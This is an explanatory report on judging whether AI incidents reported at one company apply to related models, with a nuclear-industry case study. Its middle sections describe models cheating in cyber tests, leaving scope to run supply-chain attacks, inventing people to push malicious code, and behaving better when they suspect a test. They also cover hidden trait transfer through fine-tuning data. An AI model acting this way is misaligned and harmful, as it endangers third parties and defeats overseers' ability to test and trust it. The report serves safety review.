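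AISI's advice to evaluators is slightly more permissive. AISI tells them to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, to watch evaluations as they run, and to design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit. Live monitoring would have helped Trajectory Labs, which learned from transcripts what its agents had been doing to Epoch. Full isolation is the better choice for a company that only wants to check whether its own product shares a reported fault, because that check seldom requires the live internet.

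A company that rents its model can try different versions but cannot look inside them, and the provider may withdraw an old version before anyone has compared it with the new one. It is therefore worth running the comparison soon after a report appears. Companies that use some other model can do a version of this too, by temporarily putting the reported model into their own product. If it fails there and their usual model does not, they have learned something useful about a switch they might otherwise make next year. (Whether their usual model is likely to share the weakness because the two have a common origin is a matter for experiment.)

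### What the model's provider can see

A toy maker can test its own toy thoroughly and still not know whether its rivals' toys have the same fault. The model provider is better placed to find out, because requests from all its customers pass through its systems. It can sort failures by customer, model version and date, and the pattern often suggests the cause.

If one toy maker's product gives unsafe answers and ten others on the same model version do not, the provider should look at that toy maker's instructions or tools. If all eleven get worse on the day of a model update, the update is the most likely cause. But each toy maker sees only that its own product got worse, so it may spend a week searching for a mistake in its instructions.

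The provider can also detect a change that is too small for any customer to notice. Suppose twenty customers each normally have one unsafe conversation a week, and a model update doubles the rate. A typical customer now has two. It would have two or more in about 26 per cent of ordinary weeks anyway, so it has no reason to suspect anything. The provider sees the total rise from 20 to 40, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks. (This assumes that the conversations are independent and that the provider recognises the unsafe ones.)

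Unsafe answers are harder to recognise than to count. Instructions for lighting a match look harmless in the provider's records unless the provider knows that the user is five years old. It can often guess from the customer's instructions, since a model told to play a teddy bear is probably talking to a child. But its records also include unsafe answers that the customer's own filter later blocked, and the provider cannot tell which ones. The customer knows who its users are and what its filter blocked, but it sees only its own traffic. A provider that wants a reliable count therefore has to ask its customers for this information.

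As far as the public sequence of events shows, OpenAI's advantage as the model provider did not produce an early warning about Kumma. The bear used OpenAI's model to talk, but OpenAI acted after a consumer group had bought the toy and talked to it. This may be partly because one small toy company accounts for a tiny share of OpenAI's traffic. A provider could narrow the search by looking first at customers that make products for children.

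A provider's statements after it finds a problem matter as much to its other customers. Other toy makers learned from OpenAI's public statement on FoloToy that a competitor had broken the rules and lost access. That gave them a strong reason to reread OpenAI's policies and reminded them that a toy can lose its model almost overnight, but it gave them nothing to test. Nor could they learn from the terms of the suspension what OpenAI expected FoloToy to fix, because those terms were not public. Punto Informatico reports that Google has heard about the Gemini agents, but that it is not known whether Google has strengthened its safeguards. Until Google says it has, its customers have to assume that they need their own.

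The provider has an interest in calling a failure a breach of policy, which protects its model's reputation, while the toy maker can protect its toy by blaming the model. The rerun test helps because either company can run it and show the other the result. If the bare model gives the unsafe answer to a child's question in most runs, the provider should tell everyone else who uses the model in products for children, even if the toy maker was also careless.

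Such a warning can leave out the name of the customer involved, just as a supplier's notice about a faulty test environment can. Other customers need the model version, the kind of conversation or task that triggers the fault, and some test inputs to run themselves. They also need to know whether the provider will change the model or expects them to add their own safeguards. Governments are beginning to decide which of these details providers must share by law.

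Some customers do not want the provider to keep their conversations, usually because they are confidential. Daily AI in Testing Briefing describes a new Anthropic service for them, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It sends prompt histories, records of what agents did and alerts about policy violations to storage that the customer owns and encrypts, and Anthropic retains nothing. This makes a retrospective search easier for each customer, which has its own complete records, but much harder across all customers, because no single organisation holds all the transcripts. A provider in this position could still count alerts, if its contracts allowed it. The counts might show that something had got worse after an update, but the provider would have to ask its customers for the conversations to find out what.

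## Whether models with a common origin fail in the same way

A company that uses the model named in an incident report can rerun the reported inputs on its own product. Often, though, the company uses a related model, such as an older one from the same developer or one built from the model in the report. It then has to judge, before testing, how likely its own model is to have the fault. That estimate affects how confident it can be that the fault is absent if a test doesn't find it.

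Models can be related in several ways. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a finished model, called the base model, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, and the two can have the same base model or different ones. Two models can also come from the same company, or be trained on largely the same data, without either being derived from the other.

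### Shared wrong answers

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested what they called the component-sharing hypothesis, that organisations making decisions with the same training data or the same model will produce more similar outcomes. They worried that one person might be turned down everywhere. In their tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. The results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended considerably on how the model was adapted.

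Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at far more models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. They left out the questions that both got right because any two good models will agree on those.

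When two models both answered a question wrongly, nearly every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Helm questions have three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random choice would produce 12.7 per cent agreement, and the average was 42.3 per cent.

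Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature adds to the agreement. The last row of the table combines three of their figures.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different developers | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

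A common origin matters, but less than one might expect. On Hugging Face, a shared developer and architecture together add about 14 points to a figure that is already near 40. Two companies can train separate models with the same architecture, or network design, so a shared architecture is only a rough sign of a shared base. On Helm, accuracy matters much more than the developer. A leading laboratory therefore cannot dismiss a competitor's fault just because it built its own model separately.

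Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and might attract the stronger models. Two strong models could therefore choose the same wrong answer partly because of how the question was written.

The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, while a reviewer wants to know how often one model repeats another's failures. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They would still both miss about 10 of the same questions, and might give the same wrong answer to 6 of them. That is 60 per cent agreement, but B repeated only 6 of A's 100 failures. The researchers found similar results with a measure that counts every question on which either model was wrong, which makes this less of a concern, but the 60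 per cent is still not the chance that a fault in one model is present in another.

Some pairs agreed so closely that a common origin is the obvious explanation. When two of Meta's Llama models, one based on a language-only relative of the other, both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the business software company Writer, the figure was 99.87 per cent, or about four differences in roughly 3,100 questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models. There may be a private one, or the leaderboard may have recorded one set of answers twice. Either way, a component inventory based on public documents would not have linked the two. Comparing wrong answers is an inexpensive way for a company to look for connections between models that its suppliers have not told it about.

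The same study matters to companies that use one model to check another, because a model that grades answers tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Each judge in the study overrated models less accurate than itself, and some did so especially for models from their own developer. Anthropic used Claude to review the transcripts that its wide search had flagged, so a blind spot in Claude could have affected both the behaviour and the search for it. Recognising a break-in is very different from marking a quiz, and there is little evidence for this particular case. But a company that can afford a second reviewing model should probably choose one from another developer.

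Using a variety of models doesn't make failures independent. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions and simulated a market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. A fault can therefore turn up at several companies even if they have chosen different suppliers.

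### Traits that pass through training data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reports that a model can pick up another model's preference from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but it named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. This happened only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

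That seems to give reviewers a rule for cases where a company has trained its model on the output of a model later found to be faulty. The company should worry about hidden inheritance if the two models share a base, although later work suggests that this part of the rule is too simple. If they don't share a base, it need not worry. The rule doesn't cover open inheritance, because any student model can learn bad behaviour that is visible in the teacher's text.

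In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment, mainly with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. Each dataset contained 10,000 number sequences. They asked the student models 50 different questions, 100 times each, and usually repeated the whole procedure with six separate datasets.

Their title refers to a cheap method of fine-tuning, LoRA, which Cloud and colleagues had used for their open models. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine what it does. LoRA leaves them alone and trains a small addition. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, the fine-tuned model uses

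W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the strength of the addition. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000.

As the rank increased, the inherited preference grew stronger and then faded. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and the researchers saw no transfer in Meta's Llama 3.1 either. A model that shares a base with its teacher therefore does not always inherit the trait.

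The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen student under a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers to questions about animals, up from 8.9 per cent before training. Under Qwen's default prompt, the trained student mentioned them in 0.9 per cent. A tester who used only the default prompt would have seen no sign of the change.

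Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile and an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. That should reassure developers who fear their model will inherit a fault by accident, but a trait that shows up only under certain instructions is also easy to miss in testing. A company that fine-tuned a suspect model should test it with the system prompt its customers get, and also with the one used during fine-tuning if that was different.

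These experiments tested small models and harmless preferences, such as liking wolves, which are very different from behaviour like breaking into a database. The LoRA explanation also may not apply to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not give details of the procedure that service uses.

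Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A downstream developer that fine-tunes a repaired base model should therefore repeat its tests afterwards, even if the base model passed them.

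### AISI's comparisons of whole models

AISI has tested large commercial models for behaviour much closer to the incidents of 2026. It compared several models on the same kind of task in the same set-up, which removes many of the differences that make public incidents hard to compare. Three of these comparisons give figures for individual models, each as a share of test runs.

| Model | Cheating in cyber tests | Unsanctioned action in the July incident | Complete supply-chain attack in a simulation |
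|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 2.9% (1 of 35 runs) | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 20.9% (9 of 43 runs) | – |

The middle column counts the affected runs in AISI's July incident. Counting actions instead, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol, would overstate the gap between the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected runs for Mythos 5, and AISI reports that both of Sol's actions came from a single run. By runs, the gap is about seven to one. If the two models had been equally prone to this behaviour, a split at least this lopsided towards Mythos 5 would occur by chance a little under 2 per cent of the time.

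Even that calculation is somewhat too confident, because it assumes the runs were independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within its scope. If one model had more of those runs than the other, the two models were not tested under quite the same conditions.

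The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. This is only mild evidence in their favour, because each model had only about nine runs. A model that took unsanctioned actions at the same rate as Mythos 5 would still take none in nine runs about one time in eight.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 and three other models from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, and the other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. All of them started from a history that Mythos 5 had written, so the result shows what the other models would do in that position, but not how often they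 would have reached it on their own.

The most direct evidence on related models is AISI's September test of three OpenAI models. AISI built a simulation in which a model could attack software outside the scope of its task, and switched off the filters that normally block malicious cyber activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Test results for GPT-5.5 would therefore have been a poor guide to how its successors behaved.

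The three models also differed in whether they asked for permission before attacking. Astra often did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A developer could reduce Astra's attacks by answering its requests with a clear no, but that would not help with Sol. Two models from one company can have the same fault but need different fixes.

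OpenAI reports that, in its alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Astra can still do worse on a specific test, because an average over many kinds of restriction can improve while one kind gets worse. For a company reviewing a report about a supply-chain attack, the specific test is more relevant than the overall result.

Models from the same developer look much more alike on a milder fault, cheating in tests. The Decoder, a news site, reports how often five models cheated in AISI's cyber tests, for example by using a prohibited shortcut. The rates were between 11.4 and 14.1 per cent for the three OpenAI models, and 7.8 and 9.1 per cent for the two Anthropic models. The number of runs is known only for GPT-5.4, which had 475. If the others had about as many, the differences among OpenAI's models could easily be due to chance.

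Cheating rates would have been a poor predictor of the more serious behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Sol cheated at nearly the same rate, but only Sol carried out supply-chain attacks. Mythos Preview cheated least of the five, but Mythos 5, from the same developer and with nearly the same name, was the worst offender in July. Anthropic's sandbox simulations had already shown a similar gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

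None of this tests inheritance as cleanly as the experiments with cats and wolves, because models from the same developer don't necessarily share a base, and their commercial names don't reveal whether one was built from another. Astra may have started from Sol's base or from an entirely new one. But a company that knows only the name of the model it rents has to rely on that name, which is evidently a weak predictor of serious faults.

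### When a relative looks safe for other reasons

An older model may pass a test because it lacks the skill to do what the test checks for. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never did.

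This was a test of ability, in which the models did what AISI had asked. The conditions also helped them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human defenders were watching the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, Sol's failure shows why an applicability review should assess willingness and skill separately. If Sol had received an impossible task in a sealed environment and stayed inside, it might have been well behaved, or it might have tried every way out and failed. The transcripts would show any attempts. A reviewer who counted only successful break-outs would miss them and would be unprepared if the next model broke out.

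A newer model may look safe because it detects that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If it was awareness, the newer models may still have the fault, and a customer could encounter it in a product that doesn't resemble a test.

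AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 suggests how hard this question is to settle. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often concluded anyway that the person was simulated, and it sometimes attacked even though it had agreed, when asked, that this would do harm.

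Mythos 5's statements about simulations were therefore a bad guide to what it would do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation might be simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has noticed the simulation, because noticing it may have caused the good behaviour.

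Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar problems in models from other developers, though they were worst in Mythos 5. This fits the September test, where Astra invented identities to deceive developers much as Mythos 5 had in July. As far as outsiders know, the two models don't share a base. They may resemble each other because both companies reward models for finishing long and difficult tasks, which would be a shared method in the sense of the first section. That is a guess, but it is consistent with AISI's view that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing other models. AISI adds that this information will not reveal kinds of failure not seen in earlier models.

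### How much a clean test should reassure

The starting estimate matters because tests miss things. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has the reported fault, and has a test that catches the fault with probability *c* when it is there. Assume for now that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test comes back clean, the probability that the fault is present anyway is

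p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

Suppose a model with the same base as a faulty one has a 60 per cent chance of having the fault, and a company's test catches the fault in 80 per cent of the models that have it. Out of 100 companies with such models, 60 have the fault, and the test finds it in 48 and misses it in 12. The 40 companies without the fault all pass. Of the 52 companies that pass, 12 still have the fault, or about 23 per cent.

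Now take a company with an unrelated model and a starting chance of 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 such companies, 50 have the fault and the test misses 10 of them, while the other 950 pass. Only 10 of the 960 clean results are wrong, or about 1 per cent. The two companies ran the same test and got the same result, but only the second can reasonably close its review. (All these numbers are invented. The 60 per cent has nothing to do with the rate at which models on Helm agreed on wrong answers.)

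The first company could test again. If a second test also catches 80 per cent of faults and misses different ones from the first, a clean result lowers the 23 per cent to about 6 per cent. A third lowers it to about 1 per cent, the other company's figure after a single test. But repeating the same test under the same system prompt may help very little. If the fault appears only under other instructions, as the love of wolves did, every repetition will miss it. It is better to change the prompt, the tools or the way the task becomes impossible.

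A catch rate of 80 per cent is also harder to reach than it sounds, because a model with a fault usually shows it in only some runs. If a company reads about Astra's 29.2 per cent and runs the scenario five times on its own model, it would catch a fault at Astra's rate about 82 per cent of the time. It would catch a fault at Sol's rate of 6.3 per cent only about 28 per cent of the time. If the company had started with a 60 per cent chance that its model had the fault, five clean runs would then lower that chance only to about 52 per cent. It would need 25 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of catching a fault at Sol's rate. The published rate is for the model in the news, and a related model may well have the same fault in a weaker form.

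False alarms affect a positive result more than a clean one. If the test wrongly flags one sound model in ten, the two clean results hardly change. But after a positive result, a company that started at 60 per cent can be about 92 per cent sure that it has the fault, while one that started at 5 per cent can be only about 30 per cent sure. The second company should read the transcripts before it withdraws its product.

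No experiment has yet established what the starting estimate should be for a real pair of models. A company running the identical model and version should start high. A company running a fine-tuned relative should probably still start fairly high, and lower the estimate if the fine-tuning was extensive. A shared developer justifies less confidence in either direction than many people would assume, as the example of Astra and Sol shows. Even for an unrelated model, 5 per cent may be too low if the fault is one such as recklessness on an impossible task, which has already occurred at more than one company. If the starting estimate is 30 per cent, a clean test with the same 80 per cent catch rate lowers it to about 8 per cent, which is still high for a fault as serious as attacking strangers.

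## Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island: a warning that did not reach a customer of the same supplier

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, but there were no serious consequences. On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core overheated and collapsed. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. One of its engineers had warned colleagues about the danger more than a year before the accident, but the company never told its customers.

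In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny) examined the supplier, the plant's owner and the regulator, and found that the warning had got lost at more than one of them. For most of the AI incidents of 2026, outsiders have only the information each company chose to publish.

### The same failure at two reactors

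In both reactors, water under high pressure carried heat away from the core. A relief valve at the top of a tank called the pressurizer was designed to open when the pressure rose too high and close when it fell. If the valve stuck open, the reactor lost water, and an emergency system automatically pumped in more.

The operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the reactor held. With the valve stuck open, that level rose while the pressure fell, so the reactor looked full when it was losing water. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned to keep the level within limits and to avoid "going solid", or filling the whole system with water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the flow alone, even with the valve open.

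| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | 9 per cent | Close to full |
| How long the leak lasted | About 20 minutes | More than 2 hours |
| What the operators did | Interfered with the emergency cooling as the level rose | The same |
| Result | No serious consequences | Severe core damage |

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and the amount depends largely on how hard the reactor was running before. Davis-Besse had roughly a tenth as much of this heat to remove as Three Mile Island. Its operators also stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve on the same pipe, the block valve. Neither difference involved the fault itself, so a reader who judged the Davis-Besse event by its consequences would have badly underestimated it. The commission estimated the cost of the Three Mile Island accident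 at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, and more if the owner could not repair the plant.

### What the supplier knew

In an internal memo, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer considered what would have happened if Davis-Besse had been running at full power. He thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the water would have dropped below the top of the core. The President's Commission also describes a warning from a senior engineer at the company, probably the same one, 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, that operators needed more precise instructions.

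Babcock & Wilcox also received a warning from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, who had independently worked out how operators might misread a rising level and a falling pressure. The company received his report in April 1978, took nine months to answer, and did not pass the concern on to its other customers. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors before the accident. The company did not tell its customers about those failures or emphasise them in its training.

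The commission mostly blames poor communication, saying the senior engineer's warning "fell between the cracks". The people who designed the reactors had little contact with the people who trained the operators. Babcock & Wilcox taught part of the training course for Three Mile Island on a simulator, a copy of a control room that imitates events in the plant. Before the accident, the simulator could not show the level rising while the pressure fell, which is what had happened at Davis-Besse. The two plants therefore shared a gap in training as well as a type of valve, but a list of parts would have included only the valve.

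There may also have been a financial reason. The commission found that suppliers and plant owners often had a strong incentive not to report problems that could lead to stricter rules, partly because nobody knew which of them would have to pay. But this was a general finding, and disorganisation is enough to explain the lost memo. Irregular seems to have done better at this stage in 2026, since it warned at least some of its customers within days.

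### What the regulator knew

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had also investigated Davis-Besse. In January 1978 one of its officials pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the NRC did not notify the plants. Later that year, an NRC inspector raised the interrupted cooling. After about five months without action, he went directly to two of the agency's commissioners, who took him seriously and met him a week before the accident.

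The NRC published a description of the Davis-Besse event but left out that operators had interrupted the emergency cooling. It filed the event under "valve malfunction" when "operator error" would have been more useful. A reviewer at another plant who read this would have checked the valve and probably nothing else.

The NRC's design reviews might not have examined the relief valve at all, because they concentrated on equipment classed as "safety-related". The relief valve was left out of this class because the block valve could back it up, and the block valve was left out because the relief valve came first. The licensing reviews also focused mainly on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 government study had found small leaks much more likely. Based on that study, the Kemeny Commission thought an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years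 that American plants had already run.

### What Three Mile Island would have done with a warning

Suppose Babcock & Wilcox had sent its engineer's warning to every customer in early 1978. A reviewer at Three Mile Island could have answered the four questions of an applicability review as follows:

1. *Do we have the part that failed?* Yes, a reactor from the same supplier with the same kind of valve. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #9*, calls the two reactors nearly identical.
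2. *Does the condition hold here?* Yes, because the operators have learned to trust the pressurizer level.
3. *Has it already happened here?* The relief valve stuck open at this plant too, about a year before the accident.
4. *Does the other company's fix reach us?* No. Any new instructions at Davis-Besse would stay there unless somebody passed them on.

The commission thought the warning could have prevented the accident if its recipients had heeded it. Its findings about the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, give some reason to doubt that they would have. The analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions on how to screen. They sometimes took several months to send a report to the right person. The reviewer in the training department often took several more months because he had other work. The department held one two-hour class a year on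 events at other plants. A report from early 1978 might well still have been awaiting review when the accident happened in March 1979.

Metropolitan Edison also misread some of the information it did receive. It misinterpreted a 1978 Babcock & Wilcox analysis of a certain kind of small leak and wrote the error into its emergency procedure. After a near miss in which the relief valve stuck at its own plant, the company installed an indicator light, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. On the day of the accident, the light indicated that the valve was shut when it was open, which made the problem harder for operators to recognise.

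### The remedy and the screening procedure

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to set standards for plants, inspect them and spread lessons among them. The NRC also began requiring plants to have procedures for giving their staff "operating experience", the industry's term for what plants learn from their own and other plants' events (Item I.C.5 in NRC's *Task I.C Operating Procedures*).

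The industry also set up a central network, the Significant Events Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN). *SEE-IN Program Description* lists its stages, which include an event screening sheet, an analysis of what action an event calls for, detailed field investigations, and distribution of the results with follow-up. The program separates a plant's handling of industry events from its handling of its own events. A central network can do the first screening once for every plant, but each plant still has to decide what an event means for its own equipment and staff.

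At the plant, the work comes down to five steps. Davis-Besse shows what each one involves.

1. **Receipt.** Someone collects reports from suppliers, regulators and other plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, in guidance from 1996, wants countries to share them too, and treats minor deviations and equipment failures as possible early warnings. IAEA (1996) would therefore have had plants collect a report on Davis-Besse, however little harm it had done.
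2. **Relevance.** A technically qualified screener asks whether the event could happen at this plant. It helps to imagine it in any operating state, combined with further equipment failures or human errors. By that test, an event at 9 per cent power matters to a plant running at 100.
3. **Evaluation.** People who know the affected systems work out the cause and what is different at their own plant. In Eskom's *Processing of Industry Operating Experience in Nuclear Engineering* (2024), the South African electricity company requires identified people in each department to deal with outside reports. Davis-Besse would have needed at least two of them, one for the valve and one for operator training.
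4. **Action.** The plant changes its equipment, procedures or training. Here it would tell operators to leave the emergency cooling on when the level rises and the pressure falls.
5. **Check that the action worked.** The plant could put operators in a simulator with a stuck valve and watch whether they leave the cooling on. A signed attendance sheet from a training course would not show this. The same kind of check would have exposed the indicator light, if someone had asked what it would show when the valve ignored the signal.

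The regulator also checks the process. In its inspection procedure for this area, NRC (2005) estimates 12 hours for each reactor facility. In that time an inspector can sample some reports and see whether the plant followed them up, but can hardly repeat the plant's own evaluations.

### Did it work?

After the accident, the NRC also screened information less strictly, so that more of it reached plant owners, and issued advisories sooner after an event. It has issued thousands of notices, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*.

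In a letter on a review of these programmes, the NRC reported that its own screening and feedback, and that of INPO and others, had led to fewer voluntary changes at plants than some of its staff had expected. Component failures and plant events had also fallen by less than expected. Less information than expected was reaching operators, technicians and other staff below supervisor level, and the large volume of reports was making the programmes less effective.

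The finding about operators is the most worrying, because the operators at Three Mile Island were the people who needed to know about Davis-Besse. A plant can have a full archive of outside reports, and managers who have read them, while its control room operators know about none of them. The high volume of reports is partly a result of the remedy. Before the accident, plants received too little information about one another's failures. Lowering the threshold for reporting made it more likely that an important report would arrive among many unimportant ones.

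Suppose a plant receives 2,000 reports a year, of which 40 matter (the numbers are invented). Its screener is good and passes on 90 per cent of the important reports and only 10 per cent of the rest, so the engineers receive 36 important reports and 196 unimportant ones. Only about one in six deserves their time, and after a few months they may start to skim. Raising the threshold would cut the unimportant reports, but the plant would then miss more than the four important ones it misses already. Better screening questions would help more, as would reports that state clearly which plants they apply to.

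The reviews may still have been useful. They led to some changes, though fewer than expected, and it is hard to count accidents that did not happen. The findings also do not show how much of any improvement came from outside reports rather than from better training or new equipment. The NRC kept a programme of this kind for itself. In a later internal instruction, it assigns roles in the programme to its different offices, which had exchanged little information in 1979, and expects the lessons to influence licensing and inspection.

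### What carries over to AI

The most useful parts of the nuclear procedure need no special technology. An AI developer can appoint a qualified person to read outside reports, set a deadline for a decision, and test whether the resulting fix works. Metropolitan Edison also had people reading reports, but they lacked the knowledge, instructions and time to do it well. A developer that gives the job to a junior analyst with a news feed would probably repeat the mistake.

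Warnings about AI models go out of date sooner than warnings about reactors. The lesson of Davis-Besse was still correct 18 months later because the reactors had hardly changed. By then, an AI developer may have replaced its model several times, and a report tied to one version may describe a model nobody runs any more. The reviewer then has to ask which safeguard failed or how the model behaved. A finding of "not affected" also expires sooner than at a nuclear plant, because the provider can change a rented model without any action by the customer.

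Frequent updates also help, because a model provider can sometimes correct a fault for all its customers at once, whereas Babcock & Wilcox would have had to persuade each customer to retrain its operators. An AI developer can also rerun a failure hundreds of times on its own product. Nuclear operators could not do that with a real reactor, and their supplier's simulator could not reproduce the failure that occurred at Three Mile Island.

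The number of users is a harder problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In nuclear power, a fairly small number of trained operators hold most of the information. Even so, the IAEA runs separate systems for power plants, research reactors and facilities that handle fuel. With pesticides, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state agencies may each see part of the harm. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread along the supply chain in a similar way, and suggest several reporting systems for different groups.

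Their example from aviation suggests what extra reporting channels can add. An estimated 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied only 7 per cent of the reports in the regulator's database, but they added details to another 7 per cent that had come from other sources. Similarly, a toy maker's report of an AI incident could add the user's age to the model provider's existing record.

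An institute like INPO could probably serve the few companies that train the largest models, but it could not visit thousands of downstream developers, many of which have nobody to read its reports. These developers would need something much simpler, such as a short notice from their model provider. The supplier's duty to warn its customers is therefore even more important in AI than it was in nuclear power.

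INPO's inspections may be the hardest feature to copy. Its teams include staff from other plants, and it does not publish their findings, which makes it easier for a plant to be frank. Electricity companies could accept this partly because many served separate areas and did not compete for customers. An engineer who inspected a rival AI laboratory would learn about its training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Independent inspectors would avoid some of that problem, although they may know less about how a laboratory works. The same rivalry affects the schemes that AI developers have set up for sharing information.

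Frank reporting also depends on who receives the report. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely succeed both at helping people learn from failures and at holding those responsible to account, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. The American aviation regulator handed its confidential reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. Nuclear power has a similar division between INPO, which cannot fine a plant, and the NRC, which can.

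Incident reports would be harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation. An airline can learn from a pilot's report if it knows the aircraft type, which thousands of pilots may fly. Another AI developer needs to know the exact model version, which identifies the company that made the model and, if the model is unreleased, almost certainly the company that had the incident. The body receiving the report could withhold the version and describe only the safeguard that failed. That would be enough for a developer checking its test environments, but not for one trying to learn whether it rents the same model.

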